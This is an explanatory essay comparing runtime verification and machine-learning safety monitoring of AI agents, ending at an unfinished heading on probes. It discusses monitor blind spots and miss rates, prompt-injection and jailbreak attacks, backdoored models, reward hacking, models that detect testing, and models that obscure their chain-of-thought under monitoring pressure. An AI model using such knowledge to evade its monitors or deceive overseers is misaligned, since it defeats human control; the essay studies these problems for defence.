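# Why runtime verification and machine learning safety research developed largely separately

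## What are the two fields, and what does it mean to monitor an agent?

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that checks whether a running system follows a precisely written rule. Machine learning safety research aims to prevent harm from models that learned their behaviour from data, especially the large language models behind today's chatbots. Researchers in both fields build monitors, which are programs that observe a running system and output a verdict, a score or an alarm. Both fields can now monitor the same kind of system, the AI agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, often with access to somebody's mailbox or bank account.

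Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, describe their field as the study of techniques for deciding whether one run of a system satisfies or violates a stated property. The check covers only the run that happened. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, treat that limited coverage as the trade-off for a method that is lightweight and still rigorous. Work in the field typically ends in a theorem or a tool. The field's annual conference has a separate paper category for tool demonstrations and a prize for the best one, according to RV26's *Call for Papers*. An example of a theorem appears in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which concerns a system that filters an agent's proposed actions. If the record of actions complied with the rules before, it still complies after any action the system lets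 through. The theorem includes no percentage, and it does not guarantee that the agent gets anything done, because the system returns an error call with no effect when it finds no compliant action within its allotted attempts.

Machine learning safety research covers a wider range of problems than runtime verification, and its boundaries are less clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and divides the subject into risk assessment, development, control and the resilience of society when prevention fails. It treats monitoring as part of control. A monitor can observe a model's inputs, its outputs, the activity inside the network, or its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. The results are typically measurements.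 One competition cited in the paper found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 production systems, and researchers judge a new defence by whether it lowers a number like that on a benchmark. The paper also excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, whereas Leucker and Schallhart open with a car's anti-skid system and a power plant.

Software engineers work between the two fields. They study how to build, test and maintain programs that people depend on, and they typically produce a system that somebody can deploy. Those who work on AI call a check on a model's inputs, outputs or tool use a guardrail. One example is auto mode in Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews risky commands before they run, in place of users, who approve 93% of requests. In August 2026 the company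 made auto mode the default on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

### One assistant, two policies

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reasons about an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, one for sending email and one for moving money. Suppose that it must obey two rules, both close to Ray's own:

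- Policy A: no transfer after the user has revoked access.
- Policy B: no personal data sent to an unapproved recipient.

The assistant counts as an agent because it carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Its language model produces only text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as transfer(to, amount), and ordinary software executes the request and returns the result. The trace is the ordered record of events, and researchers choose what it includes. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes the messages, tool calls and tool results but leaves out the model's internal reasoning, which machine learning safety researchers often monitor.

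A specification states which traces are acceptable. Policies A and B are specifications in English. A formal specification has an exact mathematical meaning, and runtime verification researchers often write theirs in temporal logic, a language for rules about order in time. In that notation policy A becomes

□(revoke → □ ¬transfer)

where □ means "from now on, always". At every point in the trace, if the user revokes access, then no transfer occurs from that point on. "Revoke" and "transfer" are predicates, yes-or-no statements about an event.

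Suppose the assistant produces the trace "transfer, revoke, read, transfer", and each transfer includes a short note to the payee, as bank transfers often do.

| Event | Has the user revoked access? | Verdict on policy A | What policy B requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| transfer | no | inconclusive | a reading of the note |
| revoke | yes | inconclusive | nothing |
| read | yes | inconclusive | nothing |
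| transfer | yes | violated | a reading of the note |

A monitor for policy A needs one bit of memory, which starts at zero and changes to one at "revoke". A transfer is a violation exactly when the bit is one. The verdict stays inconclusive for the first three events because a forbidden transfer could still come, and on Leucker and Schallhart's principle, a monitor should give a final verdict only when no continuation of the trace could change it. The fourth event, a forbidden transfer, makes the verdict final. Policy A is a safety property in the technical sense because every violation shows in some finite part of the trace. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, since the confirmation might still arrive however long the user has waited.

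The monitor can check actions after they happen or in real time. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal attacks, and no real conversation set off an alert at the highest severity. Those checks came after the actions. A monitor that sits between the assistant and the bank could block the fourth call, which researchers call runtime enforcement.

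Only part of policy B can be checked mechanically on the same trace. Looking up the payee on a list of approved recipients is as mechanical as anything in policy A. If the payee is not on the list, the result depends on whether the note contains personal data. "Invoice 4471" is harmless, and a simple pattern will catch a passport number. But "for the tenant in 3B, now that she's on dialysis" matches no obvious pattern and reveals something private about a woman the payee could easily identify. Recognizing personal data in a message requires interpreting what the message means, and Ray assigns that task to a fallible judge, a model that scores each message and flags those above some threshold.

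Such a judge can make two kinds of error. Its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of violations it doesn't flag. Lowering one usually raises the other. Anthropic's coding classifier shows how large this tradeoff can be. Its first stage, which the engineers tuned to flag readily, blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous, overeager ones. Adding a second stage, which re-examined the calls flagged by the first, lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 real actions.

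Policy A involves no such trade, provided that the log records revocation as an event. Pressing a "revoke" button creates that event, but if a user types "let's hold off on payments for now", some person or program has to decide whether the message counts as revocation. Most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined involved a similar problem with consent. The classifier identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user's earlier words covered the action. The difference between the two policies therefore depends at least as much on what the log records as on what the rule is about.

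Kekatos and colleagues ran into the same limit from the formal side. They took recorded runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in content an agent reads, and checked them against rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123). They blame the data rather than the logic. That seems right, because AgentDojo's traces contain no approval events, so every rule amounted to "flag any risky action". Their program also mistook some tools for the messaging service Slack for approvals at first, because it identified approvals by keyword and "Slack" contains "ack". They say this kind of runtime verification can't check policies about the meaning of free text, and policy B is one of those.

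An obvious fix is to divide the work between a language model and a temporal-logic monitor. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) have the language model label which predicates hold at each step, and the monitor check the order of events. Even small labelling models then matched or beat frontier models that judged the traces unaided. The unaided models' accuracy fell as the relevant events moved further apart. The gain would probably be smaller for policy B, because labelling is the hard part there and the monitor cannot correct a wrong label.

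### Testing, proof and training

Before release, a developer could test the system by staging a few hundred revocations and counting the transfers that follow, but this covers only the situations the developer thought to stage. A monitor checks the situations that real users create for as long as the system runs, which is why Leucker and Schallhart liken monitoring to "testing forever". A further reason to monitor AI agents as well as test them is that models can now often detect that they are being tested, as Casper and colleagues warn. Good behaviour in the staged revocations is therefore weaker evidence about real ones than it would be for ordinary software.

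A monitor checks whether one observed trace satisfies a specification. Model checking, an automatic relative of mathematical proof, checks whether every trace the system could produce satisfies it, just as a proof covers every possible run. Model checking is generally much harder to compute than monitoring, and it requires a model of the system, whereas a monitor works on a black box.

Proof before deployment requires a model of the system, which at present nearly rules it out for language models. Ferrando (2025), a runtime verification researcher, argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that their opacity, randomness and continual updates make such proof impractical and make them natural candidates for monitoring. Casper and colleagues agree about the limits of proof, saying that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Proof can still be applied to components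 around the language model. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* proves a theorem about the filter that tool calls pass through, and the theorem holds however badly the language model behaves.

Training changes the model so that it proposes the forbidden transfer less often, while monitoring leaves the model as it is. Developers combine the two, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a layered defence with safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. But the layers can interfere with each other. Training a model against a monitor's output risks making the monitor less reliable. Casper and colleagues note that a model under such pressure may learn to obscure its reasoning in the chain of thought.

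### Why so little contact?

In 2008, Leucker and Schallhart anticipated something like the present situation. They wrote that people were beginning to treat software services as autonomous agents acting under contracts, and that such systems were next to impossible to analyse before execution. They expected runtime verification to become a major technique for systems that adapt as they run. In *Safe AI* (2022), Rueß and Burton reached a compatible view from safety engineering. Traditional safety engineering methods assume that a system behaves deterministically and is completely specified before operation, but AI systems meet neither assumption.

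In principle, runtime verification researchers had much to offer machine learning safety researchers, because they specialised in checking opaque systems as they ran. Safety researchers, in turn, were learning to handle rules, like policy B, that nobody can reduce to a log entry. Why did the two fields seldom draw on each other's work, and to what extent is that even true?

Some recent evidence suggests contact between the two fields. RV26's organisers invited papers on language-model agents and on safe reinforcement learning. Alamdari and colleagues presented their temporal-logic monitors at a conference on fairness and accountability, and they discuss chain-of-thought monitoring alongside the formal literature. Casper and colleagues' companion report on agents describes a ByteDance framework that treats an agent's trace as a program that can be formally analysed. But *AgentLTL* (2026),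 which introduces a method for checking order rules on tool calls, criticises existing evaluations of agents for either stopping at single calls or relying on language-model judges. All of these works are from 2025 or 2026, so they are evidence of recent contact but offer little evidence about earlier years.

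## How did runtime verification begin, and how do its monitors work?

Runtime verification began in the late 1990s as an attempt to check programs against precise formal specifications with as little effort as a test run. Most testing at the time was ad hoc, and model checking a large program usually meant reducing it by hand to a model small enough to analyse.

The US Office of Naval Research funded one of the founding efforts, the Monitoring and Checking project (MaC), from 1997 to 2002, with cyber-security as the main application. Kannan, Kim and colleagues recall in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* that monitoring looked more feasible than proof but had no formal framework. They took their first idea from program checking, which uses the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Program checkers worked on functions such as the rank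 of a matrix, where mathematics defines the right answer and the checker needs only the input and output. A web server has no final output, and mathematics doesn't define what it should do. The MaC researchers therefore borrowed their notion of correctness from model checking, where people already wrote requirements in temporal logic.

The rules concern events such as "the gate opens", but the program consists of variables and function calls. In MaC, the program's designer had to define the events in terms of those variables and calls by hand, using a separate language. For the assistant in the previous section, one file would define "transfer" as a call to the bank's payment function, and a second would contain policy A, which forbids transfers after the user has revoked access. If the bank changed its software, only the first file would need editing. Kannan and colleagues rank this separation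 among the project's most important insights.

Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, came to monitoring from model checking. Havelund had helped to build a model checker for Java programs, but, as is usual in model checking, the number of states a program could reach grew too fast to explore. In 2000 the two began work on PathExplorer, a tool that analysed single runs instead. In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), they credit MaC and a commercial tool called Temporal Rover as inspirations, and acknowledge that their method cannot prove a system correct. They were betting that "software engineers are willing to trade coverage for scalability". They also hoped that a violation might one day trigger a recovery action in the running program. The field had no settled identity yet, and Roşu writes of that period in *ASE 2001 paper that helped shape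 the Runtime Verification field* (2016) that "we didn't know exactly what it was".

The first runtime verification workshop took place in Paris on 23 July 2001, alongside CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. The dblp bibliography page *1st RV@CAV 2001* lists eleven papers, including one on MaC's tool for Java and one on PathExplorer. Others dealt with Java assertions, distributed control programs and vehicle software. No title mentions machine learning, although one paper described an attempt to prove program properties that a tool called Daikon had inferred from observed runs. Meeting alongside CAV probably influenced how the new field developed, since it provided an audience of people who prove things about programs.

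The workshop met until 2009 and became a conference in 2010. The conference introduced a Test of Time award in 2018, and the first two winners were the PathExplorer and MaC papers from Paris. By then the field had a tool competition, which began in 2014, and a European research network with members in 26 European countries and Australia. Bartocci and colleagues point out that other communities had long monitored systems under other names, so 2001 marks the start of a self-described community more than of the technique.

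### Building a monitor for policy A

The previous section wrote policy A as □(revoke → □ ¬transfer), which looks forward from each revocation to everything that follows. A monitor has seen only the past, so it helps to turn the rule round and look back from each transfer:

□(transfer → ¬◆revoke)

Here ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". The two formulas accept the same traces, because both forbid any transfer after a revocation. The MaC researchers preferred past-time logic because they wanted to catch violations of safety properties, and such violations always show in a finite stretch of the trace. It also let them avoid reasoning about all the ways a run might continue. Havelund and Roşu's follow-up article, *Efficient monitoring of safety properties*, covers formulas of this shape, "always P", where P concerns only the past and present.

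The formula still seems to require a search through the whole history at every transfer. Havelund and Roşu avoid the search by noticing that a past-time operator can get its value from the present event and its own value one step earlier. Write revoked(n) for the value of ◆revoke after event n. Then

revoked(n) = revoke(n) or revoked(n − 1), with revoked(0) = false.

Their algorithm applies this idea to any past-time formula. It splits the formula into its parts and evaluates the smallest parts first, using one row of bits for the current step and another for the step before. Policy A has five parts: revoke, ◆revoke, ¬◆revoke, transfer, and the whole implication. Two rows of five make ten bits. But the program reads very little of the old row, and Havelund and Roşu show that one stored bit per temporal operator is enough. Inside the "always", policy A has a single temporal operator, so ten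 bits shrink to one. The result is the one-bit monitor of the previous section, now derived from the formula. On the trace "transfer, revoke, read, transfer" it computes these values:

| Event | Bit before | Bit after | Value of transfer → ¬◆revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| transfer | 0 | 0 | true |
| revoke | 0 | 1 | true |
| read | 1 | 1 | true |
| transfer | 1 | 1 | false |

Havelund and Roşu's tool generates the Java code from the formula, so an engineer doesn't have to work out how to check it using a stored bit. The code does the same amount of work for each event, however many came before.

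A more realistic assistant would let the user restore access. MaC has an operator for this, written [revoke, grant), which is true if the user has revoked access and not granted it again since. The new rule is □(transfer → ¬[revoke, grant)). Its monitor still needs one bit, which "revoke" sets to 1 and "grant" resets to 0.

Havelund and Roşu allow monitoring to begin at any moment and treat the unseen past as if the system had always been in the first state observed, which they call a best guess. This guess is a bad one for policy A if the monitor crashes after a revocation and restarts with its bit at 0, because every later transfer would then pass. Whoever deploys the monitor therefore has to save the bit somewhere that survives a restart.

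### True, false and inconclusive

In the table above, "true" means only that nothing has gone wrong yet, which is why the previous section gave the verdict "inconclusive" for the same events. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define that verdict exactly, in a semantics with three values that they first proposed in 2006. LTL stands for linear temporal logic, which was designed for infinite traces. Given a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is

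- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

Their worked example comes from C++, where the order in which a program sets up some of its global objects is undefined. If the program starts a parallel thread before the set-up is complete, the thread may rely on an object that doesn't exist yet. The rule is "no spawn until init", where "spawn" starts a thread and "init" marks the end of the set-up. If a spawn comes first, the verdict is false. If init comes first, the verdict is true whatever happens later, and the monitor can stop. Until either happens, the verdict is inconclusive.

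A monitor can never reach the verdict true for Policy A, because the user could still revoke access later and the assistant might then make a transfer. For "Every payment is eventually confirmed", a monitor can never reach either true or false, so this property is a standard example in debates about which properties are monitorable.

The definition also requires the monitor to report a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable, even if the assistant hasn't yet done anything forbidden. Suppose the assistant must obey policy A and must also make at least one transfer at some point. If the user revokes access before any transfer, the verdict is immediately false, because the assistant can no longer satisfy both requirements.

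To get such a monitor from a formula, Bauer and colleagues use automata, which are diagrams of states with arrows that tell the machine where to go on each event. The construction runs as follows:

1. Take the formula φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, a standard kind of automaton that reads infinite traces. It accepts a trace if some path through the diagram visits an accepting state infinitely often.
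3. For every state, check whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace from there. Discard the states where it couldn't.
4. Read the result as an automaton for finite traces. The one for φ now accepts exactly those finite traces that some continuation could still make satisfy φ, and the one for ¬φ does the same for violations.
5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state.
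6. Run the two side by side and merge states that behave identically. If the automaton for φ has rejected the trace, the output is false. If the automaton for ¬φ has rejected it, the output is true. If both still accept, the output is inconclusive.

For policy A, the automaton for ¬φ never rejects, because a violation always remains possible or has already occurred. The final machine has three states, "not revoked", "revoked" and "violated". The first two both output "inconclusive" and correspond to the two values of the past-time monitor's single bit.

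In the general construction, steps 2 and 5 can each increase the monitor's size exponentially, so its worst-case size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. No other way of constructing a single deterministic machine avoids this. In practice the worst case seems rare. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a well-known collection of specifications from real projects, and almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. Past-time monitors seem to need far fewer resources in theory, but some properties need longer formulas in past-time logic, so part of the complexity moves into the specification. Kannan and colleagues, who had chosen past-time logic, later called the three-valued approach elegant and noted that it makes it easy to decide when to switch a monitor off.

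### Rules about a particular recipient

Policy A applies to all transfers in the same way, whereas Policy B depends on the recipient because it forbids sending personal data to an unapproved one. The early PathExplorer couldn't express rules like Policy B because its events were names with no data attached. An engineer who knew all the recipients in advance could write a copy of the rule for each one, but an email assistant has to handle new addresses every day.

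First-order temporal logic adds variables and the phrase "for every x". The mechanical half of policy B becomes

□ ∀x (send(x) → (¬remove(x) S approve(x)))

where S means "since". In words, whenever the assistant sends something to x, the user must have approved x at some point and not removed x from the list since then. The monitor can reuse the one-step-back method if it stores a set of recipients where the earlier monitor stored a bit:

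| Event | Approved recipients after the event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| approve(Ana) | Ana | inconclusive |
| send(Ana) | Ana | inconclusive |
| remove(Ana) | nobody | inconclusive |
| approve(Ben) | Ben | inconclusive |
| send(Ana) | Ben | violated |

At the last event, the list contains an approved recipient, so a monitor that stored only a single bit for "the user has approved a recipient" would have let the message through.

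Two well-known tools store these sets differently. MonPoly, from David Basin's group at ETH Zurich, keeps tables of values and combines them much as a database does when answering a query. Its logic, which goes back to a 2008 paper by Basin, Klaedtke, Müller and Pfitzmann, includes time limits, so a rule can require an approval within the last thirty days. The tables must be finite, which rules out formulas that would require a list of, say, everybody the user has not approved. DejaVu, which Havelund, Peled and Ulus presented in 2017, encodes each value as a string of bits and represents a set of values as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-no questions about those bits. Swapping the graph's yes and no endings turns the set containing only Ana into the set of everyone except Ana, so negation takes very little computation. DejaVu otherwise keeps the structure of the 2002 algorithm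 but stores decision diagrams in the two rows instead of bits.

A simpler alternative, which Bartocci and colleagues call parametric trace slicing, splits the trace into one sub-trace per recipient and runs an ordinary monitor on each. This works well for the rule above, where every recipient's history is separate.

Unlike the propositional monitor, none of these methods uses a fixed amount of memory. If an assistant writes to a thousand approved people, its monitor must store a thousand names, and a rule about which sender supplied which account number requires storing pairs. These records are still small for a modern computer. But the methods don't solve the harder half of policy B, because something outside the monitor must still determine whether a predicate such as personal(m), for "message m contains personal data", is true.

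### From reporting to enforcing

A monitor is of limited use if it reports a forbidden bank transfer only after the money has moved. MaC's Java tool worked roughly this way, sending observations to a separate monitor while the program kept running, because its designers wanted to disturb the program's timing as little as possible. Kannan and colleagues later concluded that this choice was not completely justified, because security rules often require the program to wait for the monitor's verdict, and transmitting an observation often took longer than checking it on the spot. MaC could also change the state of the running program after a violation, which its designers called steering, but they never had a general theory of what such interventions achieve.

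Security researchers developed a theory for a narrower kind of intervention. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considers monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it violates a policy. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Schneider asks which policies such monitors could enforce, and derives the answer from the information available to them.

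The monitor observes only the current run, so the policy must classify each run on its own. This excludes policies about information flow, because whether a secret value x influences an output y depends on what y would have been in other runs with different values of x. If a run is unacceptable so far, the monitor also can't wait to see whether it becomes acceptable later, because the program might stop at that point. An enforceable policy must therefore treat every continuation of an unacceptable run as unacceptable too. Finally, the monitor has to intervene at a specific point, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after finitely many steps. Together, these three conditions define a safety property.

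In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a halting monitor can ensure that a seller who has taken a customer's money does nothing else before providing the service. But it can't ensure that the seller ever provides the service, because the seller may stop.

The paper also contains a machine for the policy "no Send after FileRead", which forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The machine has one two-valued variable and is the same as the monitor for policy A, except that "FileRead" replaces "revoke" and "Send" replaces "transfer".

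A monitor that works by halting the program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because every violation shows in finite time, but a monitor can't enforce it because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it. Basin and co-authors (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce Policy A, because the event that completes a violation is always a transfer, which the monitor can block. The rule "no revocation within an hour after a transfer" can't be enforced without forbidding all transfers, because the event that completes a violation is the user's own click, which the monitor can't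 prevent.

Halting the whole assistant because of one forbidden transfer is also rather drastic. In *Edit automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. An edit automaton sits between the program and the world and transforms the stream of actions. It can halt the program, suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action the program didn't attempt.

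Researchers in this tradition judge an enforcement monitor by two conditions. A monitor is sound if every trace it outputs satisfies the policy. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of every trace that already satisfied the policy. Each condition is easy to meet alone, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound and one that never intervenes is transparent.

A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Suppose that every transfer must come with an entry in the user's accounts, and that the assistant writes the entry after making the transfer. A trace that ends between the two is unacceptable, but the next event can repair it. If a halting monitor allows the transfer, the run may end before the entry arrives, so the monitor isn't sound. If it halts the assistant, it cuts off runs in which the entry would have followed,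 so it isn't transparent. An edit automaton can hold the transfer back until the entry arrives and then release both, so the transfer never goes through without an entry.

Schneider had considered letting a monitor notify the program of an attempted violation instead of halting it, and concluded that this option would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. That is compatible with the later result, because edit automata get their extra power from delaying actions until the monitor has seen more of the run. Delay works only if the program can continue without the results of the delayed actions. If the accounts entry has to quote the bank's reference number, the assistant waits for the bank while the monitor waits for the assistant, and neither can proceed.

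Soundness and transparency also allow different ways of correcting a trace that violates the policy, as long as the result complies. After a revocation, one monitor might halt the assistant at the first attempted transfer, while another might drop the transfers and let the assistant go on reading and answering mail. Both are sound and transparent for policy A. Most users would surely prefer the second, but the theory gives no reason to choose it.

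### What the theory takes for granted

These results depend on the monitor receiving the right events. Schneider requires the input to be correct and complete, and the monitor to be isolated so that the program can't tamper with it. Completeness is harder to achieve in practice. The "no Send after FileRead" machine works only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". Policy A has the same problem if the assistant can also move money by filling in a form on the bank's website.

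The theory also requires predicates that can be decided exactly. In Schneider's definition, each predicate is a computable function that returns true or false for every possible input, and the machine acts directly on the result. Havelund and Roşu's generated code likewise calls a function for each predicate and stores the resulting bit. Neither represents uncertainty about whether a predicate holds. This was reasonable for the software of 2000, because a method call either happened or didn't.

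Even when a monitor's logic is correct, its memory can magnify errors in the answers it receives. Suppose a program labels the user's messages. If it misses the only revocation, the bit stays at 0 and every later transfer passes. If it instead wrongly labels 1% of harmless messages as revocations, and its errors are independent, the chance that the bit is wrongly set after 100 harmless messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Once the bit is set, a sound monitor for policy A blocks every later transfer.

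The founders of MaC encountered a version of this problem in physical systems, where monitors get their events from noisy sensors. Kannan and colleagues recommend using statistical techniques to detect the events and ordinary logic to check the rules. They consider MaC's separation of event definitions from rules even more useful there than in ordinary software. Writing in 2019, they also mention systems that learn from data, which depend on inputs in use resembling their training data. Detecting inputs that differ also takes statistics. They observe that researchers had treated statistical monitoring much less formally than logic-based monitoring. It still lacked specification languages with exact meanings and an account of what it could monitor.

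## How did machine learning safety research come to monitor models?

Machine learning safety researchers began to monitor models because of a statistical problem. A trained model can fail badly on inputs that differ from its training data, often with no sign that it is failing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed this as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning.

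A robot trained to clean factory floors may use chemicals that would ruin an office. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, often while still reporting high confidence. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a learned safety check has the same weakness and may "fail silently and unpredictably" on unfamiliar data. They wanted a way to detect such failures and statistical assurance about how often they would happen. Runtime verification theory relied on exact predicates and did not cover this problem.

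Another of the five problems, scalable oversight, arises because good supervision takes a lot of time. The robot's owner could judge its work well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that after every training run. Training therefore relies on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested making careful judgements in a few cases and learning from them when to trust the quick signals. Many of today's monitoring systems combine a quick check on everything with a slower check on a small part.

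Amodei and colleagues mentioned formal methods only briefly in the paper. They praised a project that formally verified the aircraft collision avoidance system in the United States, but said that formal verification is "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. That remark concerns proofs about a learned model, which a monitor doesn't need. They also described a learning helicopter with a hard-coded override that makes it climb when it gets too close to the ground. This is runtime enforcement, though the paper doesn't call it that. They thought such overrides worked well when designers knew in advance the few things that could go wrong, but doubted that anyone could list them all for a system running a power grid.

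### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Later in 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple detector for unfamiliar inputs and a standard way to score such detectors. A network that sorts images into classes computes a number zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

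pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The detector takes the largest of these probabilities as its score and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. The method requires no extra training. The score is a poor measure of confidence when taken literally. For example, a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The detector still works fairly well on noise because real digits usually score higher.

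Hendrycks and Gimpel measured their detector's success by the chance that it scores a random familiar input higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gets 50%. The detector reached 95% when the network had learned from small pictures of objects and the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes. It reached only 61% when a network that labels parts of speech had learned from newspaper text and the unfamiliar text came from weblogs. Weblogs closely resemble newspapers, so the detector did worst where the difference was subtle.

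*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Progress on images was fast at first. The method in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

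Large language models learn from so much of the web that, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has become blurry. *AP-OOD* (2026) adds practical obstacles to detecting unfamiliar inputs, including that developers keep their training data secret and that text outside such broad data is hard to find. Unfamiliarity is also a weak indicator of harm in these models. The note about a tenant on dialysis violates policy B but is written in ordinary English, so a detector of unusual inputs would have no basis for flagging it.

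### Monitoring becomes a named problem

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring included detectors that warn human operators of anomalies and flag new kinds of misuse. It also included calibration, which makes a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that people know when to override it. Another part of monitoring was searching models for hidden functions, such as one that makes a face recogniser let in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

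Hendrycks and colleagues compared deploying a model to running a nuclear power plant or an aircraft carrier, where operators depend on alarms. A detector therefore had to catch most hazards and raise few enough false alarms that operators would keep paying attention. They didn't expect to borrow much from software engineering. They argued that safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, and that methods for software would probably not carry over to machine learning, where a model's behaviour comes from inscrutable weights and there are no separate modules to inspect.

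Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both the 2016 and 2021 research agendas. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the 2016 detector paper, the 2021 agenda and the main 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Developers now use several kinds of learned monitor, often together. The simplest is a classifier that scores how likely the user's message or the model's reply is to be harmful. The system blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

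Anthropic built classifiers of this kind against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Its engineers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. They measured how well the system resisted attacks absent from its training, how often it refused harmless requests, and how much computation it added. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

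*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces the separate input and output classifiers with one that evaluates the whole exchange, so it can assess a reply in the context of the question. A monitor that uses less compute screens the traffic first. The paper measures robustness mainly by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that human attackers find per thousand queries.

OpenAI similarly combines checks that take little compute with checks that take more. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied its September model, describes a fast classifier that decides only whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the reply to a category on a threat list and blocks the reply if that category is high-risk.

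Developers can also download ready-made classifiers, usually called guard models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a comparison of fourteen open guards by Harsh and colleagues, who found that the share of harmful cases caught varied widely and was unrelated to the guard's size.

### Language-model judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a pair (M, P), where M is the model and P is the prompt. Developers can change the judge's criteria by editing P, without retraining the model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors.

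The judge in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), for example, receives the user's request, the available context with the source of each part, and the full trace. It is instructed to assess separately whether the agent stayed within the scope of the request and whether it did anything unsafe, "even if explicitly requested by the user". It is also told not to flag harmless discussion or read-only operations merely because harm is conceivable. The judge then gives the trace a single score. Other judges produce a yes-or-no verdict in a fixed format, and one variant in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) must also name the type of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote evidence.

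Designers have to decide how much of the trace to show the judge. In *ORBIT* (2026), one judge receives only the current message or tool call. It returns a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the system blocks the action if the score is 0.5 or above. This takes little compute, but the judge couldn't enforce policy A because it can't see earlier messages in which the user may have revoked access. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compares a range of options, from showing the proposed call alone to showing the entire transcript, which takes the most compute. In one intermediate option, another copy of the language model summarises the tool results.

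Researchers usually score a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) did this on 250 computer-use tasks. It reports how often the judge and experts agreed, how often they would have agreed by chance, and how many unsafe runs the judge caught. The benchmark contained 50 more tasks in which the danger was a malicious pop-up window. These needed no judge, because the coordinates of the agent's click showed whether the attack had worked. The two groups of tasks differ in the same way as policies A and B.

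### Probes on internal activations

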